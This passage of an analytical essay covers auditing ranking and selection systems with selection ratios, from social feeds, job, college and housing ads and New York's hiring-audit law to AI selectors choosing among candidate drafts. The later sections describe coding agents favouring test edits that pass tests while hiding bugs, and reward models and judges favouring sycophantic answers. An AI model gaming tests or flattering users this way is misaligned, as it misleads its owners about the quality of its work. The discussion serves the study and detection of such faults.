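The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but the type of account mattered more than its politics. The ratios were 1.31 for conservative activists and 1.25 for liberal activists, but 0.41 for conservative news outlets and 0.44 for liberal ones. Liberal outlets had a larger share of the chronological feed, so their share fell by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for conservative outlets. Part of the difference between conservative and liberal posts may therefore come from the algorithm showing less news.

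Gauthier and colleagues also found that users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party identification and feelings about the other party didn't change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on views.

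One likely reason is that users followed conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them afterwards. These follows also change the chronological feed, which serves as the baseline. Among people who began on the chronological feed, being assigned to the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by nine percentage points, an increase of about 60%. The 95% interval was wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

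An increase of nine points, or 60%, is a rise from about 15% to 24%. Suppose such a user's algorithmic feed then contains 26% conservative posts. That is about 1.1 times the share in the user's current chronological feed, but 1.7 times the share in the feed the user would have had without the algorithm. An audit that uses the current chronological feed as its baseline misses most of the effect.

Ranking can change the supply of posts too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts will spread and adjust what they post, which gradually changes what everyone can see. Ranking could therefore affect the chronological feed of a user who has never turned the algorithm on.

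### AI agents as test users

Auditors can control a user's history better by simulating the user. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account, liking posts and following authors to fit one of 14 fixed personas. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. For right-leaning personas, it also contained fewer left-leaning posts.

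The researchers then varied the age, gender or location visible to X while keeping the persona the same, as in a paired audit. The average effects were mostly close to zero, but individual personas showed significant effects in both directions. These significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, so roughly half could be false positives.

If language models react to posts differently from people, X will learn the wrong tastes and show the accounts an unusual feed. This is a bigger problem when comparing the algorithmic and chronological feeds than when comparing accounts with the same persona, because those accounts react in the same way.

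Results for any feed can also go out of date quickly. An August 2026 study of 715 American users found that X tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, X's former head of product said the company had since cut recommendations of such "rage bait" tenfold.

### Paired job ads

If a job ad reaches mostly men, the ad platform may not be the cause. More men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. The platform may also have favoured people with relevant qualifications, which US employment law can permit.

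In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for these explanations by running pairs of job ads at the same time for the same audience. The jobs in each pair required similar qualifications, but the employers' workforces had different shares of women. For example, one pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. An algorithm that had learned this pattern would show the Instacart ad to relatively more women.

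The design works without knowing the base rate. Let *o* be the share of women among qualified people who were online during the campaign. Only the platform could calculate it. If women make up a share *s*₁ of the people who saw the first ad and *s*₂ of those who saw the second, dividing one selection ratio by the other gives

(*s*₁ / *o*) / (*s*₂ / *o*) = *s*₁ / *s*₂

In one LinkedIn test, women made up 54.5% of the identifiable viewers of the Instacart ad and 49.2% of those of the Domino's ad. The first share is 1.11 times the second, whatever the value of *o*. If *o* is 52%, the separate selection ratios are 1.05 and 0.95. If it is 60%, they are 0.91 and 0.82. (The difference between the ads is about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance.)

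The cancellation can hide a skew that both ads share. If the platform showed both ads to too few women, *s*₁ and *s*₂ could be equal, and the auditor would find no skew. The method can detect that the platform treated two ads differently, but can't show that it treated either one neutrally.

The audit covered pairs of job ads for delivery drivers, software engineers and sales associates, and each pair was shown to three audiences. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a significant gender difference that matched the difference between the workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine tests showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant.

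For those ads, the researchers asked the platforms to find likely applicants. When they instead asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine tests. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

Similar job requirements rule out differences in qualifications, but not in interest. Women may be more likely to click on an ad for Instacart, in which case Facebook's predictions could be accurate. Imana and colleagues argue that this would still not justify the skew, because the legal exception they discuss covers qualifications, not how likely people are to engage with an ad.

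### Ads for colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same design to race, pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of viewers, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences of Black people from one set of areas and white people from another, and inferred viewers' race from their location. They then swapped the areas and repeated the tests.

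With neutral images, the for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black viewers in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. Using images from the colleges' real ads, which included students' faces, increased the difference. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

Studies have linked for-profit colleges to higher loan defaults and lower earnings, so the skew could do harm. But the audit measured who saw the ads, not who enrolled or what happened to them.

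### An official baseline for housing ads

A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice required Meta to compare the audience of each housing ad with an official base rate. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works. The base rate covers everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the ad views these people received. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the housing ad's views. Dividing the delivery ratio by the eligible ratio would give something close to a selection ratio.

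The settlement uses differences instead. It adds up the absolute differences between the two ratios across groups and halves the total, which it calls the variance. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men receive 40% of an ad's views and women 60%, the variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

or 10%. The corresponding selection ratios are 0.8 and 1.2. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance by gender at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%.

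This variance measure can miss the exclusion of a small group. If a group with an eligible ratio of 5% never sees the ad and everyone else's share rises to 100%, the variance is only 5%, although the excluded group's selection ratio is zero.

Meta reduces variance by automatically changing how much an ad bids for different users. The researchers tested this system with ads for products other than housing, such as a hair product and golf. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad to switch the system on. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the system and was below 10% in all 18 with it.

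The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system on. This is partly circular because it assumes the system works. Their tests show that the system makes delivery more consistent between ads, but they can't confirm that delivery reaches the right level.

Delivery was more balanced with the system on, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. A selection ratio can therefore move towards 1 without more people in either group seeing the ad.

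### Neighbouring positions in a ranked list

Many systems rank candidates instead of picking one. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) adapts the outcome test to this case. An auditor needs to know each candidate's position, group and outcome, but not the information used to rank them.

If a ranker optimizes only for outcomes, it puts the candidates with the best prospects first. On average, each candidate should then do at least as well as the one directly below, whatever their groups. Suppose that when a woman ranks directly above a man, recruiters respond to 10% of the women and 12% of the men. Swapping these pairs would improve the list, so the ranking doesn't maximize the outcome.

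Comparing neighbouring candidates in a list reduces the problem of infra-marginality, because they usually have similar expected outcomes. If expected outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.09 in a list of ten and 0.01 in a list of 100. The test can still miss a bias smaller than the typical gap, so it is more sensitive for long lists.

The researchers tried the method on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that decided which members to notify about a job. It scored members on how likely they were to apply and to get a recruiter's attention. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers ranked up to 11 notified members by score and compared each member with the next.

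When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten positions, and the difference was significant at eight. Men also did better when they ranked directly above women, as expected if the ranking is right. The algorithm was therefore ranking men too low for its objective. The researchers could also see the scores and confirmed this by finding that men had better outcomes than women with the same score.

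InstaJobs was an easy case because members received notifications individually, so their rank couldn't affect their outcome. On a search page or in a feed, a higher position attracts more clicks. Suppose moving up one place raises clicks by 25%, and the higher-placed candidate gets ten clicks while the lower-placed one gets nine. The lower-placed candidate would have received about 11 in the higher position, so the order is wrong even though the raw click counts seem to support it. An auditor needs an experiment that shuffles positions to measure this effect.

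The outcome can also be biased. If recruiters unfairly give men more attention than equally qualified women, the test may indicate that the algorithm should rank men higher. Because the test only checks whether a ranking serves its objective, it can't detect an unfair objective.

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies a benchmark test to automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using such a tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results. The main measure, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, is the impact ratio:

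impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Employers must report it by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. In an invented example, a tool selects 180 of 700 applicants, or 25.7%.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.17 |
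| C | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The selection ratio divides a group's rate by the overall rate, while the impact ratio divides it by group A's rate. Group B is therefore over-selected relative to all applicants but under-selected relative to group A. The impact ratio also depends on the group with the highest rate, so if that group is small and has a high rate by chance, every other group's ratio falls.

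A candidate-based ratio compares applicants for the same vacancy, whereas an impact ratio may combine many vacancies. If women apply mostly for jobs with low acceptance rates, their impact ratio will be low even if men and women have the same acceptance rate for each job. Similarly, payment history explained the whole approval gap in the earlier lending example.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences near the top, where hiring decisions happen. If two groups have the same average score but one has a wider spread, half of each group scores above the median and the impact ratio is 1. But an employer who interviews only the highest scorers will favour the group with the wider spread, as in the Heckman-Siegelman example. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the proposed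 rules, found that the measures for scores underestimated bias in a range of theoretical examples.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also doesn't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters override the tool, the two approaches could give very different ratios. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the exclusion.

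### Compliance with the New York law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

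The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations.

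### Who controls the candidate list

| System | Baseline | Who controls the candidate list | Rejected candidates visible to outsiders? | What the audit measured beyond selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter and X feeds | Posts from followed accounts, in time order | Platform | No, except some posts from followed accounts | Users' feelings, preferences and political views |
| Job and college ads | A second ad for the same audience | Platform, within the advertiser's targeting | No | Nothing |
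| Housing ads on Meta | The eligible audience's share of all ad views | Meta, within the advertiser's targeting | No, only totals that Meta supplies to a reviewer | Number of people reached and cost |
| InstaJobs | The next person in the ranking | LinkedIn | No | Applications and recruiters' attention |
| New York hiring tools | The group with the highest selection rate | Employer or its software supplier | No, only a published summary | Nothing |

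Only the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues measured a lasting effect on people, a shift in political views, and it is debatable whether that shift counts as harm. The ad audits show unequal exposure to opportunities, but not how many people missed out on a job or chose a worse college as a result.

Even an official reviewer may have little access to a platform's data. Meta proposes and pays the firm that checks its housing ads, though the Justice Department must consent to the choice. According to Imana and colleagues, the firm receives totals for each ad from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. It can't inspect Meta's internal data and doesn't run test ads, so it can check Meta's arithmetic but can do little to verify the counts Meta supplies.

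Browser extensions don't solve the problem either, because X discards most candidate posts before it sends anything to the browser. The extension in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) intercepts the posts that X sends and reorders them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used one that could also add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. These tools let researchers test other rankings without the platform's help.

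### What access an auditor needs

To calculate a selection ratio for a feed, an auditor needs records from a random sample of the times users opened it. Each record should include every post the scoring model ranked, the posts shown to the user, and the model version. Lists of posts from before and after each filter would also help show whether a skew arose in gathering, filtering or scoring.

Auditing an ad auction requires a slightly different record because the auction chooses among ads, not people. For a given job ad, the auditor needs a record of every auction the ad entered, whether it won, and the user's gender. Suppose the ad enters 100,000 auctions, 52% of them for women, and wins 2,000, 45% of them for women. The selection ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.52, or about 0.87. The share of entered auctions that were for women is the base rate, which Imana and colleagues had to cancel out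 in their job-ad tests.

The log should also show why the ad lost. Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. With these three numbers for each competing ad, an auditor could tell whether women saw the job ad less often because rivals bid more for them or because Meta predicted they were less likely to click.

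For a hiring tool, the auditor needs records of all applicants for each vacancy, including those earlier filters rejected, along with the tool's recommendation and the employer's final decision.

Much of this information is private, but for each feed the auditor needs only the number of posts the model ranked, the number it showed, and how many in each group were flagged. A platform could run the auditor's labelling program on its own computers and release only these counts. Adding random noise to the counts would further protect users, though too much would hide small effects, especially for rare flags.

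The auditor would still have to trust the platform to supply complete lists, though test accounts and test ads offer a partial check. An auditor who has placed an ad knows whom it targeted and when it ran, so the ad should appear in the platform's records of the auctions it entered, including the ones it lost.

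## What over-selection reveals about the objective

A complete log of candidates shows how strongly an optimizer favours a flagged category, but not whether it should. To judge the coding agent's ratio of 1.5 for test edits, the auditor has to find out what the edits achieve.

### Five explanations for a high ratio

Some flagged actions serve the real goal. When a task changes what a function should return, the old tests are wrong, and a good selector picks the draft that updates them.

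The objective may instead omit a harm. A selector that rewards progress can correctly predict that more tests will pass after an edit that weakens one of them, but its score doesn't account for a bug that the weakened test lets through months later.

A score can also measure its target inaccurately. It may overrate test edits, for example by predicting that they lead to a passing result more often than they do. Or its errors may average zero for every category but be larger for test edits, which makes test edits more likely to get the top score in a long list.

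Flagged actions sometimes correlate with quality. If a generator tends to put test edits in its best drafts, a selector that selects for quality will also over-select test edits. The keyword in the alignment tampering experiment by Hahm and colleagues is an extreme example.

The label may also be wrong. Suppose three-quarters of the flagged edits are legitimate updates with a selection ratio of 1.9, and the rest are improper edits with a ratio of 0.3. The overall ratio is 0.75 × 1.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.5, although the selector is filtering out most of the improper edits.

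The table shows what an auditor should see under each explanation. "Full value" means the benefit of an action minus all its costs, including any the score leaves out.

| Explanation | More candidates (higher N) | Rewriting to remove the feature | Measuring outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the real goal | Score and full value rise together | Score and outcomes both get worse | Flagged actions do as well as others with the same score |
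| Omitted cost | Score rises, but full value lags or falls | Score falls and the omitted cost disappears | Flagged actions match others on what the score measures, but have a lower full value |
| Overrated or noisier score | Gap between score and outcome tends to widen | Score falls without a matching loss if the score overrates the feature; no clear pattern if it is only noisier | High-scoring flagged actions do worse even on what the score measures |
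| Travels with quality | Ratio and quality rise together, but only with this generator | Score and outcomes hardly change, or improve | Flagged actions do as well as others with the same score |
| Wrong label | Depends on what the label caught | Depends on what the label caught | Flagged actions do no unusual harm, and the ratio changes after relabelling |

Changing N is the least informative of these checks, because the ratio can rise with N under all five explanations. It helps only if the auditor also tracks outcomes. Rewriting is the best way to tell whether a feature is useful or merely correlates with quality. Measuring outcomes is the best way to find a downside that the objective omits.

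Several explanations can hold at once, and one can lead to another. In the keyword experiment, the generator's link between keyword and quality made the reward model itself biased, and human raters would have passed on the same link. In a survey by Hahm and colleagues, people chose an answer with the keyword over one without it in 36% of cases, and did the reverse in 1.3%. Two standard methods of training on such preferences raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%.

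### The optimizer's curse

Noise alone can cause over-selection, because taking the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose a selector compares three drafts, each worth 10 points, and one is flagged. Its estimate for an unflagged draft is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and its estimate for the flagged draft is equally likely to be 7 or 13. All the estimates are right on average, but the selector picks the flagged draft whenever its estimate is 13, which is half the time. A random pick would choose it a third of the time, so the selection ratio is 1.5. With one flagged draft among eight, the ratio is 4.

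The chosen option also tends to look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

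If all the options are equally good and the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's overestimate averages 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between options reduce the overestimate, but less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average for three options spaced one standard deviation apart as 0.54, not 0.22. The optimizer still picks the best of those three 73% of the time, so an overestimated winner is not necessarily a bad choice.

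Noise does more harm when it differs between categories. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the score's errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 for unflagged candidates and 1.2 for flagged ones. Flagged scores then have about 1.25 times the standard deviation of unflagged scores, as in the earlier example where the optimizer over-selected a rare flag more in longer lists.

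With normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is its score multiplied by the variance of true values over the variance of scores:

- unflagged: score × 1 / (1 + 0.75²) = 0.64 × score
- flagged: score × 1 / (1 + 1.2²) = 0.41 × score

When two candidates both score 3, their expected values are about 1.9 and 1.2, but the optimizer treats them as equal. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the scores in this way before comparing them. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a fair objection for a one-off decision. The objection is easier to answer for an optimizer that makes thousands of similar choices, because its owner can measure outcomes and estimate the shrinkage for each category.

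Scores and outcomes diverged in a task Khattar and colleagues studied, in which a robot had to place a frying pan and the verifier made errors in predicting where objects would be. Raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted reward of the selected movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their reward under accurate physics fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The researchers picked this task because it showed the problem clearly, so the average effect across tasks is smaller.

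### A strong preference can be justified

Rewriting a candidate shows whether a feature affects the score, but not whether it should. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared which version reward models, language models acting as judges, and people preferred.

The size of a model's preference is a poor guide to whether that preference is an error. The models preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in only about 15% of cases. They disagreed in more than half of cases for vague answers and jargon. The language-model judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

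Human approval is an imperfect measure of value, though, because people may like a tidy list that leaves out what they needed to know. The study was also small, with 100 pairs per feature and three judges each.

The source of the score matters too. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a reward comes from an objective check, such as a proof checker, a bias towards bad answers is best seen as a specification failure. A reward learned from people's comparisons may instead reproduce the raters' own bias. In their analysis, this depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose raters favour agreement with a user's false belief by 60 to 40 in nine out of ten comparisons, and favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds are

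0.9 × log(60/40) − 0.1 × log(99/1) ≈ −0.09

so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores corrections slightly higher on average, even though raters usually preferred agreement.

### Outcomes of the chosen actions

The easiest outcome check to run uses only actions the optimizer has already taken. Gaebler and Goel's test, which combines decision rates with outcomes, also applies to optimizers. If the optimizer selects flagged candidates at a higher rate than unflagged ones, and the flagged candidates it selects turn out worse on average, it is probably applying a lower standard to them. The test is inconclusive if they turn out better.

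The general version of their theorem suits an optimizer well because it allows outcomes measured in amounts, such as money saved, and doesn't require a fixed cut-off, which best-of-N doesn't have.

The theorem assumes that the candidates' expected values have the monotone likelihood ratio property and, roughly, that the chance of selection responds to value in a similar way for both categories. An optimizer may violate either condition. The second may not hold if the score is noisier for flagged candidates. The lists can also mislead if the generator proposes test edits mainly on turns where all the other drafts are poor. Test edits will then win more often and turn out worse than the average choice, even if the scoring is perfect.

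### Testing near ties

An auditor can avoid much of this by comparing candidates from the same list that the optimizer rated almost equally:

1. From the mixed sets, take pairs of one flagged and one unflagged candidate with nearly equal scores, close to the top of the list.
2. Restore the saved situation twice, run one candidate in each copy, and let the agent finish the task both times.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the labels measure the full value of each result.
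4. Average the flagged value minus the unflagged value over all the pairs.

If the objective ranks candidates by expected full value, flagged and unflagged candidates with equal scores should have about the same value on average. If the flagged candidates do worse, the objective overrates them. Comparing candidates with equal scores avoids infra-marginality. The comparison can also include rejected candidates, because an auditor can run a rejected draft, while a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

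The flagged candidate should score slightly higher than the unflagged one in some pairs and slightly lower in others. If it usually scores higher, the auditor can plot the difference in value against the difference in score and read off the difference in value where the scores are equal.

A separate measurement of the outcome the score is supposed to predict helps explain over-selection. If flagged candidates match the others on that outcome but have lower overall value, the objective omits something that lowers their value. If they do worse on that outcome, the score is inaccurate.

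Repeating the test at different score levels helps identify noise. In the Gaussian example above, the flagged candidate's expected value is 0.23 lower at a score of 1 and 0.69 lower at a score of 3. A fixed omitted cost would produce the same gap at both levels.

### A worked case

Suppose a coding agent's selector scores each draft by the estimated chance that the task will end up passing its tests. Its selection ratio for test edits is 1.5. An auditor finds 200 near ties between a test edit and another draft, runs both drafts in each pair, and has reviewers look for hidden bugs. A pass is worth 100 points to the owner, and a hidden bug costs 150. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

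| | Test edits | Other drafts with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Task passes | 72% | 70% |
| Task passes but hides a bug | 18% | 6% |
| Average value of passes | 72 | 70 |
| Average cost of hidden bugs | 27 | 9 |
| Full value | 45 | 61 |

The pass rates are almost equal, so the score predicts passing about equally well for both kinds of draft. But test edits are worth 16 points less once the owner counts hidden bugs, which the objective leaves out. If results within a pair are independent, the standard error is about 5.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

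The conclusion depends on how bad a hidden bug is relative to the value of a pass, which people may dispute. Test edits pass 2 percentage points more often but hide bugs 12 points more often, so the selector's preference for them is justified only if the owner thinks a hidden bug does less than a sixth (2/12) as much harm as a pass does good. An audit should report this break-even ratio along with the result.

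If test edits had passed only 60% of the time, the score would be overrating them by its own standard. If they had passed 70% of the time and concealed bugs in 6% of cases, the near ties would give no evidence against the objective. The ratio of 1.5 could then reflect useful test edits, or a generator that puts them in its better drafts.

### When the near-tie test works

The test requires a measurable outcome. A hidden bug qualifies if reviewers can find it, but damage to a company's reputation is hard to trace to one command. A simulator can replace real execution when running both actions would be dangerous, as long as it doesn't share the score's errors. Re-scoring movements with accurate physics worked for Khattar and colleagues because they had added the errors to the verifier themselves.

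The harm must also appear within the measurement period. In the worked case, suppose the reviewers stop after two weeks, when only a third of the hidden bugs have surfaced. They would record bugs in 6% of the test-edit runs and 2% of the others, and the gap in full value would shrink from 16 points to 4. That is less than one standard error, so the test would miss a serious fault.

Near ties can be scarce. With eight independent drafts per turn and a base rate of 2%, about 15% of lists contain both flagged and unflagged drafts. If one in ten of those lists has a suitable near tie, collecting 200 pairs takes about 13,000 turns. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 250,000 turns. The auditor could instead generate extra drafts for saved situations until a match appears, but those matches might be unusual.

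Returning an agent's environment to an earlier state can also be impractical, as Bhandari and colleagues note, for instance when the agent works on a user's own machine. Their selectors also return a choice without scores. The auditor could run such a selector many times on the same list of drafts, shuffling the order, and treat two drafts as nearly tied if it picks them about equally often.

### Judges that can't rank the candidates

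A correlation between an objective's scores and quality isn't enough to defend the objective, because the correlation can be weaker among the options the optimizer is choosing between. For *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference ratings of quality. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

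The lower figure is the relevant one because an optimizer chooses among answers to one prompt. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, and the judge's scores and the reference ratings often agreed on which prompts had better answers. That agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help an optimizer choose among answers to the same prompt.

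Rescaling the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five other judges but barely changed their choices. Those judges captured 19% to 69% of the possible improvement, so the problem is much worse for some models than for others.

Ties were a large part of GPT-5's difficulty. It used only about 20 different scores, two-thirds of the pairs tied, and 99% of the prompts had a tie for the top score. Asking it to compare two answers directly worked much better. When two answers had different reference ratings but GPT-5 had scored them equally, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

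These ties let the auditor do a version of the near-tie test without running anything twice. If an optimizer breaks ties at random, chance determines whether the flagged or the unflagged candidate runs, so the auditor can compare outcomes from the ordinary log. The comparison should group lists by the flagged share of the tied candidates, since flagged candidates win more often where they are more common. The auditor also has to check that tie-breaking is random, because a program may take the first candidate on the list.

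An optimizer that can barely tell its candidates apart will have a selection ratio close to 1 for almost any flag, even one that marks actions it should avoid.

### The penalty that restores the base rate

Once an audit has found over-selection, an obvious response is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every flagged output. Shapira and colleagues work out how large λ must be during training to return the flagged share to its base rate. As before, r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the base model's flagged outputs, and m₀ its average over the unflagged ones.

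Ideal training multiplies the odds of a flagged output by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from every flagged reward multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ). The odds return to their original level when m₁ × exp(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If this value is negative, training already reduces the flagged share, so Shapira and colleagues set the penalty to zero. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase on a given prompt, their method changes the result of training least, as measured by KL divergence.

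When flagged and unflagged rewards are Gaussian with the same spread, λ is the difference between their averages. In general, it also depends on β. In the earlier example where a few unflagged outputs have very high rewards, the penalty is about 0.40 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 2.

λ can be read as the penalty on flagged actions that is missing from the objective, but only if the goal is neutrality. The formula uses only the scores, so it can't measure how much harm the actions do.

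In the earlier comparison of training with best-of-eight (β = 1.55), flagged outputs scored 0.5 higher on average and the odds ratio was about 2.2. Penalizing flagged outputs by 0.5 brings the odds ratio to 1, which restores the base rate. If the harm the objective omits is actually 1.5, the penalty should be 1.5 too, and the odds ratio should fall to about 0.21. If the harm is only 0.2, the odds ratio should be about 1.6, and restoring the base rate would suppress useful actions.

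A penalty also needs a reliable way to detect flagged outputs. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors, for example by producing answers that endorse a user's mistake too subtly for it to detect. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which controls only the average. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they didn't test their own formula in training.

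### Why 1 is often the wrong target

An optimizer with a good objective should select harmful actions less often than their base rate and useful ones more often, even if the useful ones look suspicious. It should select flagged actions at their base rate only when the flag is unrelated to value, as an applicant's name should be in hiring.

In Bhandari and colleagues' results, selectors that under-selected malformed commands and over-selected package installations improved the pass rate. A security team might well flag installations, but a selector that chose them only at their base rate would probably solve fewer tasks. A selector should also avoid repeating failed commands. A language-model judge found such looping in 42% of Qwen3.6's attempts and 24% of K2-Horizon's when no selector was used. Selection reduced those figures by 14 to 18 percentage points.

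Their theoretical condition for improvement doesn't involve neutrality either. Selection can't lower an agent's expected result if the chosen actions have at least as high a value, on average, as the generator's typical action in the same situations. An action's value is the expected final result if the generator continues without selection afterwards. But if the measure of the final result omits a harm, so does this condition.

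The best target is the ratio that an accurate score would produce from the same lists. Suppose flagged actions are rare, their full value averages one standard deviation below that of other actions, and values in both groups are Gaussian with the same spread. An accurate optimizer would then have a ratio of about 0.17 with eight candidates and 0.06 with 64. If the flagged actions' full value instead averages half a standard deviation higher, the right ratios are 1.9 and 2.9, so a ratio of 1 would be a fault in either case.

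An auditor can estimate the target by measuring the full value of every candidate in a random sample of lists and counting how often a flagged candidate is best. This takes many measurements, and the optimizer's curse affects them too, so the auditor needs to shrink the noisy ones before comparing them. For a rough answer, the auditor can write down before the audit whether the ratio should be well below 1, near 1 or well above 1, and why.

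### The case for the ratio as a screen

The strongest argument for the selection ratio is that auditors can measure it before any harm occurs. In the insurance example from Beale and colleagues, fines and boycotts may come years after the software sets its prices. Auditors could see a ratio of 5 for exploitative strategies immediately, when an outcome test run in the first month would find nothing.

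The ratio also takes little work to calculate. A program can label thousands of logged drafts overnight, whereas the near-tie test in the worked case needs 400 complete runs and a review of each result. An owner can calculate the ratio for dozens of flags after every update, then reserve outcome tests for the flags whose ratios are far from their targets or have changed sharply. Labelling errors that stay constant between versions matter less for this purpose, because they are unlikely to cause a sudden change.

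### The case against using it alone

Without outcomes, though, a ratio of 1.5 fits a selector that makes the agent better equally as well as one that makes it worse. The five explanations also require different repairs. An omitted cost needs a new term in the score, noise needs shrinkage, and a link between the flag and quality needs a change to the generator. If the actions serve the real goal, the selector needs no repair. An owner who sees only the ratio may choose the wrong repair. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, for example, penalizing the keyword would have led to worse answers.

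Low ratios can be just as misleading. Selection with the faulty verifiers that Khattar and colleagues tested looked slightly safer than no selection, but it was far less safe than selection with an accurate verifier.

The danger is greatest if a regulator or manager makes the ratio a target. An optimizer's owner can bring it to 1 for every flag by selecting actions at random, which would lose all the benefit of using an optimizer.
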